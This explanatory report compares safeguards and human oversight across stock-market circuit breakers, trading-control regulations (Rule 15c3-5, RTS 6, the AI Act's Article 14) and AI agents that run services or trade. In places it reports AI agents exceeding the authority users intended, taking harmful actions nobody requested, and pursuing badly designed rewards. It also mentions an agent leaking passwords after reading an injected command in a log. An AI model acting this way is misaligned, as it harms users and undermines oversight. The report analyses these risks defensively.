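Anthropic examined real-world sessions that its safety systems had flagged and used a model to grade the harm. It found serious harmful actions that users had not explicitly requested in 2.4% of the auto mode sessions and 6.3% of the manually approved ones. Users chose which mode to work in, so the classifier may not account for the whole difference.

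Anthropic has since added "hard denies" for actions such as sending a user's code or passwords to an outside service. The classifier is designed never to approve these actions, even if the user asks. Hard denies are weaker than PTE's hard blocks because a user can still switch out of auto mode or run the command personally. But either takes a separate, deliberate step, whereas Citigroup's trader could dismiss 646 warnings with one click in the window that displayed them.

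## Stock exchanges that halt trading on price thresholds

The faults at Knight and Citigroup each lay inside one firm, and stopping that firm's orders would have ended the trouble. Share prices can also collapse without any firm making a mistake, when sellers keep arriving after buyers have left. Exchanges protect against this with circuit breakers, which automatically suspend trading for everyone once a price has moved too far or too fast.

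US exchanges redesigned their circuit breakers after the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010. That afternoon the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell about 9% below its previous close and rebounded within minutes. Some shares briefly traded for a penny. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

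### How the buyers disappeared

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies. At 2:32 p.m., one large investor's program began to sell 75,000 of these contracts. It aimed to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time. High-speed traders bought some of the contracts and then rapidly resold them to one another. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster.

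Meanwhile, offers to buy E-mini contracts were running out, according to *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* by Berman (2010), an SEC adviser who had worked on the investigation. Traders were offering to buy about 100,000 contracts at the start of the day, fewer than 50,000 by mid-afternoon and 15,000 by 2:40. Some four minutes later, they were offering to buy only about 1,000, and the price had dropped more than 5%.

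Most traders could not easily have predicted this. The number of orders close to the current price stayed steady for most of the afternoon, and the gap between the best buying and selling prices remained small even as prices fell, so a threshold on either measurement would have given little warning. The change was visible only in the full list of orders, including those well away from the current price.

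### A five-second pause in the E-mini

At 2:45:28 p.m., software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. The software looks for a chain reaction among stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell once the price falls to a set level. Each sale can push the price down to the level that triggers the next. The pause prevents such orders from carrying the price outside a range set for the contract (Institute for Financial Markets, 2011). During the five seconds, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange carried out no trades.

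The CFTC and SEC found that selling pressure eased and buying interest grew during the pause. In a statement on their report, CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, urged all markets to adopt similar pauses. It said the E-mini reopened near 1,056.50 points and rose by more than 40 points, or almost 4%, in three minutes while share prices were still falling.

The company was promoting its own product, and prices often rise after a pause that starts at a sharp low, whether or not the pause helped. Stronger evidence comes from the large seller's program, which sold about half of its 75,000 contracts after 2:45, while the price was recovering. The recovery therefore can't have come from an end to that selling, and buyers must have returned.

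Few of them can have investigated during the five-second pause, which is too short for a person to find out why a price is falling but long enough for a trading program to send new orders. Trading stopped automatically, and nobody had to answer a call for the pause to end.

### Slow trading on one exchange

The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) set "liquidity replenishment points" for its stocks to handle fast price moves. When a price reached one, the exchange could switch that stock from automatic trading to a manual auction, according to WatersTechnology's *Industry Seeks Market-Wide Circuit Breakers*. The slower pace was supposed to give more buyers and sellers time to arrive.

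No other exchange had this rule. Other exchanges trading the same stocks carried on automatically, so a seller in a hurry could send orders there. In May 2010, regulators suspected that this mismatch had worsened the crash. Euromoney's *CFTC and SEC review the flash crash* quotes the SEC's chair, Mary Schapiro, blaming "disparate trading rules and conventions across the exchanges".

The interviews that followed gave this theory little support. Berman says the investigators expected to hear a lot about the NYSE's rule, but the firms that had stopped buying told them it had not hindered their trading. These firms worried instead about how many stocks had reached their price points, which they took as a sign of extreme conditions. The NYSE's pauses may therefore have served as an unintended alert that encouraged buyers to leave.

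### Many firms pausing at once

Most of the missing buyers were market makers and similar firms, which offer to buy and sell throughout the day and earn a small margin on each trade. Their programs also paused if prices moved too fast or the firm reached a limit on its losses or holdings, and people then decided whether to resume.

Those people first had to work out whether the prices were real, because a 20% fall in a large company's shares within minutes looks much like the result of a faulty data feed. According to Berman, firms said they couldn't keep trading if the data was wrong, and didn't necessarily want to if it was right. Knowing whether the data was right therefore did little to bring them back.

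The CFTC and SEC found that some firms offered worse prices or smaller quantities, while a significant number withdrew completely. Others went back to trading by hand, but their staff could follow only some of the stocks the programs normally covered.

Each pause made sense for the firm that paused, but together they left many stocks with almost no buyers. Procter & Gamble shares were down 23% at one point and 36% a minute later. Berman notes that nobody in the market had been willing to spend even $25 million on them at the 23% discount. The price rose by more than 25% over the next five minutes.

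In some stocks, the only offers to buy left were "stub quotes", placeholder prices of a cent or so that market makers had posted because the rules required them to quote some price. Sellers' programs accepted them. The exchanges later canceled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities, all made at prices at least 60% away from the securities' value moments before.

A firm can't tell by testing its own price threshold whether other firms' programs will pause at the same time as its own. Suppose 20 firms make a market in a stock, and each firm's program pauses on one day in 100. If the pauses were independent, ten or more firms would practically never pause on the same day. If all 20 programs watch the same price and use similar limits, they all pause together on one day in 100, and the stock loses all its market makers. Each firm's own records show the same rate of pauses in both cases.

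Berman concluded that many firms already had sensible pauses, but that these happened at different times and in different ways. He compared the result to a stadium in which half the crowd is standing and half is sitting. Regulators responded by making everyone stop at the same time.

### Market-wide halts

The exchanges already had a rule for halting trading in a crash, but it didn't apply that afternoon. A 10% fall in the Dow would stop trading only if it happened before 2:30 p.m. The Dow fell about 9%, a quarter of an hour after that cutoff, so even a 10% fall would not have stopped trading.

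The current thresholds, which the exchanges adopted in 2012, are based on the fall in the S&P 500 from its previous close. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), by a group of exchanges and trading firms, sets them out.

| Fall in the S&P 500 | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. to the close |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 13% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
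| 20% | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day |

The 7% and 13% halts can each happen only once a day. If the index falls 7%, recovers and falls 7% again, trading continues.

These percentages did not come from a formula. After the Dow fell 22.6% on October 19, 1987, the exchanges set their first thresholds at 250 and 400 points, then equal to 12% and 19% of the index. They raised the thresholds to 350 and 550 points in January 1997, but the Dow was climbing, so the percentage drop needed to reach them kept shrinking. When the 350-point threshold first halted the market, on October 27, 1997, the Dow was down only 4.54%. It had fallen that far on 11 earlier days since 1945, and SEC staff saw little evidence that the market had been short of buyers.

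In 1998 the exchanges switched to percentage thresholds of 10%, 20% and 30%. These seemed too high after the flash crash. The MWCB Working Group says the industry in effect compromised between the 1997 and 1998 levels. The group considers the result appropriate but concedes that "surgical precision" isn't possible.

A fall of 7% during the day happened only 16 times between 1962 and the group's report in 2021, so there are very few false alarms, but regulators also have little evidence for choosing between 7% and, say, 8%.

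### Price bands for single stocks

A market-wide halt doesn't protect a single stock that collapses while the others hold steady. In June 2010, the SEC approved a trial rule that paused trading in a stock if its price moved 10% or more within five minutes. The rule covered S&P 500 stocks at first, and soon about a thousand large companies. However, this kind of pause begins only after a trade at a bad price, and a single mistaken trade can trigger it.

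Price bands have since replaced the single-stock circuit breaker. Under the "limit up-limit down" plan described in the SEC's *New Measures to Address Market Volatility*, exchanges may not execute trades in a stock outside a band around its average price over the previous five minutes.

| Type of stock or fund | Width of the band, up or down |
|---|---|
| Large companies and some heavily traded funds, above $3 | 5% |
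| Others above $3 | 10% |
| $0.75 to $3 | 20% |
| Below $0.75 | 75% or 15 cents, whichever is less |

A price band blocks individual trades too far from a stock's average price. For example, a stock that has averaged $100 can't trade below $95. Some bands double in width near the close. If the market for a stock stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds, the exchange that lists the stock automatically pauses trading in it for five minutes. A single absurd order therefore can't go through at a penny or halt the stock by itself.

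The bands limit how fast a price can fall, so a stock can lose a lot of its value without a pause if it falls slowly enough. When a stock falls steadily, its five-minute average is about equal to its price two and a half minutes earlier. To reach a 5% band, the price has to fall about 5% in that time, or roughly 2% a minute. At 1.5% a minute, a stock could lose about 15% in ten minutes without a pause. That may be the right outcome if the company has announced terrible news, since the bands are meant to pause trading when buyers are missing, and a slower fall gives buyers time to appear.

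### August 24, 2015

The bands had their first severe test on Monday, August 24, 2015, after a wave of selling in markets abroad. Before trading opened at 9:30 a.m., the most heavily traded fund that tracks the S&P 500 was down more than 5% and the E-mini had fallen to its own 5% limit, according to the SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015). The index never fell by the 7% needed for a market-wide halt, but trading in individual securities paused 1,278 times that day.

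Most of the halts were in exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and trade like a single share. Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs* reports an estimate of more than 1,000 halts in such funds, or about 85% of the total. The TRADE's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* instead attributes all 1,278 halts to 327 exchange-traded products. If 327 is correct, trading in each product halted between three and four times on average under either count.

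A fund's price normally stays close to the value of the shares it holds, because traders buy the fund when it is cheaper than those shares and sell it when it is more expensive. On the morning of August 24, traders often couldn't calculate that value. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* says that nearly half of the securities the funds held had not started trading at the NYSE's opening, because of the exchange's own safeguards. Those safeguards therefore removed information that traders needed to keep fund prices within the thresholds of another safeguard, the trading halt.

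This can't be the full explanation, because a large fund that follows the Nasdaq 100 was also extremely volatile, and all the shares it holds trade on Nasdaq, a different exchange. But it would help explain why trading in so many funds stopped repeatedly. A five-minute pause gave traders time to send new orders, but it was too short if the underlying shares were still closed when it ended.

### March 2020

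The market-wide halt first stopped trading under the current thresholds in March 2020, as the coronavirus spread. It did so four times in eight trading days, each time at the 7% threshold, according to the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (MWCB) Working Group.

| Date | Start of the halt | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 9 | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.01% | −7.6% |
| March 12 | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.58% | −9.5% |
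| March 16 | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.18% | −12% |
| March 18 | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.83% | −5.2% |

On March 16, the halt began one second after the market opened, before most of the 500 companies' shares had completed their opening auction. The working group considered whether to prevent halts so early in the day and recommended no change.

The halt mechanism worked as its designers intended. More than 9,000 stocks and funds stopped trading promptly, and after each halt every stock in the S&P 500 was trading again within 15 minutes of the scheduled restart. Options exchanges had to cancel about 5,000 trades that went through after the halts began.

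It is harder to establish whether the halts calmed traders. The working group found that prices became less volatile soon after trading resumed, and *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*, published by the World Federation of Exchanges, was similarly favorable. Both organizations represent exchanges, which designed the halts. Prices also tend to settle after an extreme moment even without a halt, so comparing them before and after overstates the halt's effect.

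*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* tries to correct for this with a difference-in-differences method, which compares the change after a halt with the change in a comparison group over the same period. It found that immediately after trading resumed, prices were more volatile and the gap between buying and selling prices widened. But trading volume rose, and people bought more of the stocks that had fallen hardest. The paper concludes that the halts helped stabilize the market. A halt that brings buyers back is still useful even if prices are more volatile when trading resumes, though the index fell below the 7% level again on all four days.

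### Does a threshold attract prices?

Traders know the thresholds in advance. Critics of circuit breakers argue that this makes a halt more likely, because traders rush to sell before it begins. Economists call this the magnet effect.

A simple model shows how it could work. Suppose a fund must sell some shares today, and selling them in a hurry costs an extra 1% of their value. Let q be the probability that a halt comes before the fund has finished, and h the cost of being caught in it. Hurrying is worthwhile when

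q × h > 1%

If the halt lasts until the next morning and the fund puts the cost of waiting at 5%, it will hurry whenever q is above 20%. Its sales then push the price closer to the threshold, which raises q for every other seller. But if the halt lasts 15 minutes and costs the fund 0.5%, hurrying isn't worthwhile even if the halt is certain.

The effect reverses if sellers expect a better price in the auction that reopens trading than in a falling market. They may expect this because the auction collects orders from everyone who arrived during the halt. In that case h is negative, and sellers slow down as the price nears the threshold. However, buyers may also prefer to wait for the auction, leaving fewer of them just above the threshold.

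The best-known evidence for a magnet effect comes from China. In January 2016, its stock exchanges introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The market closed early twice in the first week, and the authorities then dropped the rule. Later that year, a subcommittee advising the SEC cited signs that selling in China had intensified near the 7% threshold, and proposed moving the first US threshold back to 10%. The same effect may have occurred in New York in October 1997. After the first halt ended at 3:06 p.m., the Dow fell another 200 points in 24 minutes, reaching the threshold that closed the market for the day.

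The MWCB Working Group disagreed, citing data from March 2020. On March 11, the index fell 6.07% and rebounded before reaching 7%. On the four days with halts, it fell past 7% to a different low each day but never reached 13%. The group concluded that neither threshold had drawn prices toward it. Its one member who had also served on the subcommittee agreed that the new data showed no need for a 10% threshold.

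This evidence is weak because how far prices fell after a halt is a poor measure of whether people rushed to sell before it. Three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening, after bad news overnight, so there was little trading before them to study. Prices came closest to the 13% threshold on March 16, but the last slide that day began at 3:25 p.m., when the 13% halt stops applying. If the day's low, a fall of 12.18%, came during that slide, as the close at −12% suggests, traders had no 13% halt to sell ahead of.

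The two sides may be describing different rules. The Chinese threshold and the second one in 1997 could leave a seller unable to trade until the next day, whereas the US threshold of 7% delays a seller by 15 minutes. In the model, only a long halt gives people a strong reason to trade before it starts. Of the US thresholds, the one at 20% is therefore the most likely to attract prices, because it closes the market for the day. The working group drew no conclusion about it because the index has never come close to a 20% fall under the current rules.

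### What people do during a halt

During a market-wide halt, traders can cancel old orders and, on most exchanges, enter new ones. They read the news, check that their data is correct and decide what they would pay. Firms whose programs have paused can use the 15 minutes to restart them, so more programs are running when trading resumes. Since October 2020, CME has reopened the E-mini five minutes before the stock market, which gives everyone a current price for the index before the auctions.

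A halt gives everyone in the market time, but it doesn't assign the problem to a particular person as an on-call page does. Trading restarts on schedule even if nobody has found out why prices fell.

Resuming trading after a fixed time is reasonable for a fall like those of March 2020, when there was no fault to repair and thousands of people needed time to agree on new prices. It works badly when something is broken. On August 24, 2015, no single trader could have opened the shares that were not yet trading, so the funds resumed after five minutes with the problem unresolved, and many soon stopped again. An on-call page about the same problem would have stayed open until someone resolved it.

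Exchange staff have assigned tasks. On each of the four days in March 2020, the NYSE opened a conference call with other exchanges and the regulators when a halt looked likely, before the index had fallen 7%. CME did not receive the stock market's automatic halt messages, so its staff waited on the call for the NYSE's announcement and then stopped trading in their own contracts manually. This took about a minute, during which some 4,400 contracts were traded. The staff could act that quickly because they were already listening and had only one task.

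They had also had chances to practice, because the industry tests the halt four times a year and each exchange must take part at least twice. After March 2020, the working group recommended that the most important trading firms also join at least one test a year and confirm that they can receive the halt messages and send orders for the restart.

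## What the law requires of automated trading and of human oversight

A trading halt protects everyone in a market, but each firm is still responsible for the orders it sends. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) set out the main US duty in Rule 15c3-5, often called the Market Access Rule. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6, covers firms whose software makes decisions such as when to trade, at what price and in what quantity. Article 14 of the EU's much broader AI Act requires that people can oversee AI systems used for purposes the Act classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* reproduces the text as amended to July 2026.

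The three texts regulate different parts of the exception path.

| | Rule 15c3-5 | RTS 6 | AI Act, Article 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Required, but the broker chooses the numbers | Several types required, but the firm chooses the numbers | Not required |
| Call | Immediate reports of completed trades | Alerts within five seconds | Not specified |
| Person | Surveillance staff receive the reports | The trader and an independent monitor, with skills and authority | Someone able to understand and override the system |
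| Stop | Software refuses orders over the limits | Software refuses orders and disables repeating strategies; staff can cancel all open orders | A stop button or similar, ending in a safe state |

### The US rule on orders before they reach the market

Before the SEC's market access rule, some brokers let customers send orders to an exchange under the broker's name without any of the broker's own checks. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access* (2011) now requires every broker with direct access to an exchange to have controls "reasonably designed to systematically limit" its financial exposure. The controls must reject orders that exceed a preset credit or capital threshold, orders outside appropriate limits on price or size, and apparent duplicates.

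These controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so a customer can't raise its own limit. As a narrow exception, a broker may hand certain regulatory checks to a customer that is also a broker. JD Supra's *SEC Issues FAQs on Rule 15c3-5 for Broker Dealers with Market Access* reports the SEC staff's view that the customer must be better placed to carry out the checks and must not be trading for its own account.

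The rule regulates the threshold and the stop more closely than the person. Surveillance staff must receive immediate reports of completed trades, but these reports don't identify which trades need attention, so they aren't alerts. The rule also doesn't give anyone a deadline for responding. This omission is reasonable if the software refuses every bad order, because nobody then has to respond in time.

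The protection therefore depends on the limits the broker chooses. A broker that considered only its own losses would probably set them too high, because other traders bear part of the cost when a mistaken order moves prices. The rule's stated aim, quoted in FINRA's *Market Access*, includes protecting other market participants and "the stability of the financial system". (FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, is the industry's own body for supervising US brokers.) But the rule has no formula for turning that aim into a dollar limit.

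Brokers must also test their controls periodically, and the chief executive certifies the controls every year based on those tests, according to FINRA's *Market Access Rule*. The rule was already in force when Knight's router malfunctioned, but the firm had a limit that no software enforced.

### Europe's rules for trading by algorithm

RTS 6 is much more detailed. Before an order leaves the firm, software must check it against limits on price, value and volume, and a maximum number of messages to the exchange. The software must also count how often a strategy repeats. After a preset number of repeats, the system switches off "until re-enabled by a designated staff member". A working counter could have cut off Knight's old program without anyone having to read an email. The rule also requires a person to approve the restart, whereas an exchange's halt ends on schedule.

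RTS 6 lets a firm override its software's block on an order only temporarily, for a specific trade, and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management staff must verify the order and a designated person must authorize it, so a trader can't override the block alone.

The monitoring rules are the closest any of the three texts comes to describing an on-call system. While a firm is sending orders, both the trader in charge of the algorithm and an independent risk control team must watch its trading. Alerts must appear within five seconds of the event that triggers them. In five seconds at its average pace, Knight would have built up another $12 million of unwanted positions and lost about $850,000. Citigroup's algorithm would have sold about $8 million of shares in the same time.

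RTS 6 sets a deadline for the alert but not for the staff who respond to it. They must respond "in a timely manner", and the firm must take remedial action as soon as possible. If staff take five minutes to respond, the permitted delay in the alert is less than 2% of the total time. The Citigroup case shows that a fast alert can achieve little on its own. In that case, 284 alerts reached the right screen within seconds, but nobody contacted the trader.

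The European Commission tried to make sure that the people overseeing automated trading could act. A firm must employ enough staff with the necessary skills, and its risk and compliance staff must have "sufficient authority to challenge" those who run the algorithms. Exchanges and regulators must be able to reach the monitoring staff at all times. The firm must test its contact procedures, including those for outside trading hours, so that people with enough authority can reach one another in an emergency. Compliance staff must either have access to the emergency control that cancels orders or be in contact with someone who does.

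That control, which RTS 6 calls "kill functionality", must let the firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every exchange. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) was asked whether this had to be a single button. Its answer, *Kill functionality* (2017), describes the required result, which is that the firm can cancel the orders at once. But canceling open orders doesn't reverse completed trades, and a faulty program can send new orders a moment later. Firms therefore also need a way to shut down the algorithm itself without disrupting the market. They must also know which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order, information that would have helped Knight's staff as they searched for the source of the firm's unintended orders.

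Before using an algorithm, a firm must set limits on the number of securities, the orders, the positions and the trading venues. Once a year, it must test whether its systems and controls can handle twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. Such a test might have exposed the weakness in Knight's monitoring tool, which fell behind when trading was heavy. But a runaway program can produce far more than twice the previous peak, so a monitor could pass the test and still fail.

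The UK kept RTS 6 after leaving the EU. The UK text still includes the emergency control, the limits on orders and the five-second deadline. The FCA Handbook's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) lists October 23, 2025, as the date of the last update to the chapter that contains them.

### The AI Act's duty of human oversight

Article 14 covers uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI in regulated products under Annex I, such as lifts and toys. It applies first to the provider, the company that develops the system. The provider must design the system so that the people assigned to oversee it can understand what it can and cannot do, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar means of halting it "in a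 safe state". A stop button on the propeller device that shut down working engines would not have met this standard if pressing it left the aircraft without thrust.

Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. A provider can warn of this bias in the manual, but it can do little to keep someone alert after hundreds of correct recommendations.

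Article 14 lets companies decide whether a system alerts a person and at what threshold. A system that never alerts anybody could comply if a person can monitor it well enough, and so could one that asks for approval of every decision. The oversight measures only have to suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. The Act requires an approval step only for certain systems that identify people by their faces or other physical traits. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Police and border authorities are exempt where the law considers this requirement disproportionate.

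Article 26 of the Act requires the deployer, the organization that uses the system, to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Article 14 does not apply yet, so there is no record of how companies will interpret the duty or how strictly authorities will enforce it. It was due to apply to Annex III uses from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July, postponed it. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027, for Annex III and August 2, 2028, for Annex I.

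### What supervisors found

RTS 6 has a longer record. The *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) by the FCA, the British regulator, covered ten firms that trade with their own money. All ten had adequate controls to check orders before they reached the market. Many ran these checks on an internal server, so an order that broke a limit could not leave the firm.

The FCA found more problems with the people. At some firms, it was unclear who was responsible for the controls, and some compliance staff had a weak understanding of how they worked. Some lists of algorithms did not specify who was approved to operate each one. Several firms also had too few staff for the large volume of alerts about possible market manipulation. Security teams face the same shortage, although market manipulation alerts usually lead to an investigation rather than an immediate stop.

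These findings come mainly from the firms' own assessments and supporting documents, along with a data request and meetings. These sources are good evidence of whether a control exists and who is responsible for it, but much weaker evidence of how it would work during an incident. The description "adequate" also gives little indication of where the firms had set their limits. The FCA asked two firms for attestations, formal statements that they would make the necessary progress, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a reply to a freedom of information request.

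EU regulators carried out a joint review in 2024 because an order from Citigroup had set off a fall in Nordic share prices in 2022. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) reports that most firms had built controls into their trading, but that their practices varied and were "not always robust". The briefing gives national regulators non-binding guidance on what to look for.

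Much of ESMA's advice addresses weaknesses like those at Citigroup. ESMA doesn't count a block as hard if a trader or trading desk can override it, and traders shouldn't be able to get around a hard block by splitting the order. ESMA also strongly recommends soft blocks, set at lower thresholds. Repeated soft blocks should alert the monitoring staff, so that the trader isn't the only person who sees them.

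ESMA also recommends that traders do more than click to dismiss a soft block, for instance by entering the order's details again. This would probably stop some careless overrides, but it might not have stopped Citigroup's, because a trader who has confused two fields can type the same number into the same wrong field twice. Asking for the order's total value in dollars would be a better test, since the trader would have answered $58 million and the system could have compared that with the $444 billion order actually entered.

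Another recommendation is that when software divides a large order into small ones, firms should apply limits to the original order as well as to each piece, and check that the pieces don't add up to more than the original. But a basket may consist of hundreds of original orders, each below its own limit. To catch a mistaken basket, a firm needs a limit on the whole basket or on the trader's total exposure. RTS 6 requires limits on traders' and desks' exposure only "where appropriate".

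In the US, FINRA has found brokers that set unreasonable capital and credit thresholds, according to FindKnowDo's *FINRA Highlights Compliance Focus for 2026*, a summary of FINRA's annual report.

### AI agents that trade

Regulators have so far applied existing rules to AI agents instead of writing new ones. *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, by FINRA's Greg Ruppert, describes the agents that brokers were beginning to explore (published January 27, 2026, according to Orrick's *FINRA publishes agentic AI overview within financial services*, 2026). Some devise trading strategies and carry out the trades, with varying levels of human oversight. Others monitor trading or review alerts about it, so one agent could end up checking another's trades.

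FINRA's *GenAI*, a chapter of its 2026 oversight report, warns that agents may act without human approval or exceed the authority the user intended, and that people may struggle to trace how an agent reached its decision. It suggests that firms consider "where to have 'human in the loop'" oversight, but doesn't require an approval step. Ruppert's article creates no new duties either.

FINRA intends its rules to be technology-neutral, so they still apply when firms use AI agents. The Market Access Rule applies to an order whether a person, an ordinary program or an AI agent produced it. If an agent tries to buy a thousand times too many shares, the broker's software should refuse the order, as it would a person's.

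A size limit is less useful against an agent that pursues the wrong goal through many trades of normal size. FINRA lists as a risk that badly designed rewards could lead an agent to make decisions that harm investors. A capital threshold would eventually limit the firm's losses, but an agent that makes money at customers' expense might never reach it.

In Europe, Article 14 of the AI Act doesn't fill this gap because ESMA notes that the Act does not currently class AI trading as a high-risk use, although the list is reviewed every year. RTS 6 therefore remains the main source of oversight duties for a trading agent, even though it doesn't mention AI.

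ESMA treats trading as algorithmic if a computer determines any part of an order, such as its price or timing, even when a person approves each order. RTS 6 therefore still applies, and the firm must still build automatic limits.

In the same briefing, which the Dutch regulator AFM also publishes, ESMA expects firms setting those limits to consider the full range of signals their AI might produce. ESMA warns that many small adjustments to a model can add up to a major change that nobody has tested. It suggests that firms consider retesting a model after retraining it, which could mean frequent testing if the model learns continuously.

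### The criticism that oversight duties excuse bad systems

Some scholars doubt that requiring human oversight protects anyone. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He cites research suggesting that people are poor overseers who defer to bad recommendations, override good ones and often can't tell the two apart. He argues that requiring oversight anyway makes flawed algorithms look safe enough to use, which lets agencies adopt them and vendors sell them, and lets both blame the overseer when the algorithms cause harm.

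The first step fits much of the evidence from other fields, such as the test in which Anthropic testers approved most of the planted dangerous commands. The second is harder to prove because it requires knowing whether the agency would have rejected the algorithm without the promise of oversight. Green studied decisions about people, such as whether a defendant should wait for trial in jail. Overseers rarely learn whether such a decision was right, whereas a trader can often see a mistake in the firm's positions within minutes.

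*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also objects that Article 14 of the Act relies on oversight without evidence that it works. An interviewee in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, complains that too many people see oversight as "a panacea".

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish compares human operators to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. She argues that operators absorb the blame for an accident, even if they had little control over the technology, and so protect its reputation. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a light on the control panel showed that a valve had received the signal to close, not that it had closed. Another is Air France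 Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot handed control to a crew with little practice at flying by hand at that altitude.

In the two trading cases, regulators departed from this pattern by penalizing the firms, Knight and Citigroup. Under RTS 6, a firm is also fully responsible for software it buys. But these rules determine only which company is responsible, and that company can still blame an employee internally.

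Naming a responsible person can make this risk worse, but Knight's 97 emails went unanswered partly because no one was responsible for answering them. The person named therefore needs the means to act as well as the duty.

### Duties that an inspector can check

One reply to Green is that the law can require things that are easier to verify than good judgment. An inspector can send an oversized order through a test system and see whether the software refuses it. They can also compare the time of an event with the time of its alert, call the emergency number at night, count the staff on a shift and ask one of them to cancel every open order in a drill. Checking whether an overseer is "aware" of automation bias is much harder.

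This is a good defense of RTS 6, which relies on software to refuse bad orders and on people mainly to handle what gets through. The limits still work if the person monitoring is distracted. According to AFM's copy of the briefing, firms should also record how often each control triggers and use those counts when they review that control. A soft block that triggers 200 times a day, or a hard block that has never triggered in five years, would then at least lead the firm to question its threshold.

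The defense is weaker for Article 14. An inspector can test the stop button, but a firm can pass that test even if nobody there knows when to press it. Green's own proposal goes further. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify its use and show evidence that the planned oversight works, and the public could then review the case. Tests with planted errors could supply some of that evidence, but Article 14 doesn't explicitly require them.

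Under both laws, testing a control on its own can also miss a badly chosen setting. Citigroup's $2 billion hard block worked as configured and would have passed an inspector's test with a $3 billion order. To find the weakness, the inspector would have had to ask what a typical order was worth and try one a hundred times larger.

The automatic limits of RTS 6 would be difficult to copy in many of the areas that Article 14 covers. An order has a price and a size, and software can compare both with a limit before the order is sent. When hiring software rejects an applicant, no number in the file shows whether the rejection was wrong, so a person has to look. An employer could still set a threshold on overall rejection rates, for example by calling someone when the software rejects women much more often than men with similar qualifications.

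## AI agents that answer the alert before an engineer does

For years, online services have let software make simple repairs. A script can restart a crashed program or delete old logs when a disk fills up, and page an engineer only if that doesn't help. Facebook has a system, dating from 2011, that reboots servers and fixes hardware problems, according to LeadDev, a publication for software managers.

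Such scripts work from a fixed list of faults and remedies, so engineers can test each remedy in advance. But a remedy that works every time can hide the fault. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of a payment program that keeps filling up its memory. Restarting the program speeds it up for a while, but the fault remains until somebody withdraws the faulty release. A script that restarted the program every night could hide the fault for months without paging anyone, so it should count its repairs and call a person after, say, three.

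An agent built on a language model can work on faults that nobody listed in advance. It reads the alert, searches the logs, and picks its next search based on what it finds. Some agents then propose a repair, and a few carry it out. In some companies, the agent also decides whether to page an engineer.

### An investigation at Kiro

*How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent used by the team behind Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool. The team runs the servers that carry users' requests to the AI models.

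At 2:33 a.m. on a Sunday, an alarm went off because one model's answers were stalling partway through. The monitoring software opened a ticket, and a dispatcher program normally starts a separate agent session for each ticket. The agent has an index of 107 playbooks and opens the full text of a playbook only when it matches the ticket. The agent measured and classified the fault, and ruled out other explanations.

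After 13 minutes and 35 seconds, the agent posted a diagnosis that customers were affected and that the cause was either a bug or a problem with adding capacity. It recommended a next step and linked each claim to the search behind it. The engineer on call still had to decide whether to escalate the problem or deal with the bug, because the two remaining causes required different responses. After reading the diagnosis, the engineer gave that decision in one typed sentence.

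The agent has read-only access to the team's AWS accounts, so it can't use them to restart a server or delete data. Somarouthu reports that 96.9% of the agent's tool calls only read information and that the team can put controls on the rest. Engineers review any new playbook the agent drafts after an unfamiliar incident.

The 96.9% is a poor measure of safety. About three calls in 100 would do something other than read, and those could comment on a ticket or delete a database. The read-only access is much better protection, though it doesn't prevent prompt injection. Slides from a 2026 conference of USENIX, a computing association, describe an agent that leaks passwords after reading an attacker's command in a log.

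This is Amazon's account of its own product, and the team chose which incident to describe. The time is still impressive, since the median company in incident.io's benchmark needed 13 to 20 minutes just to confirm that an incident was real. Somarouthu's claim that a human investigation wouldn't have started at that hour is less convincing, because in the same benchmark the median first message from a person came within about ten minutes even at night.

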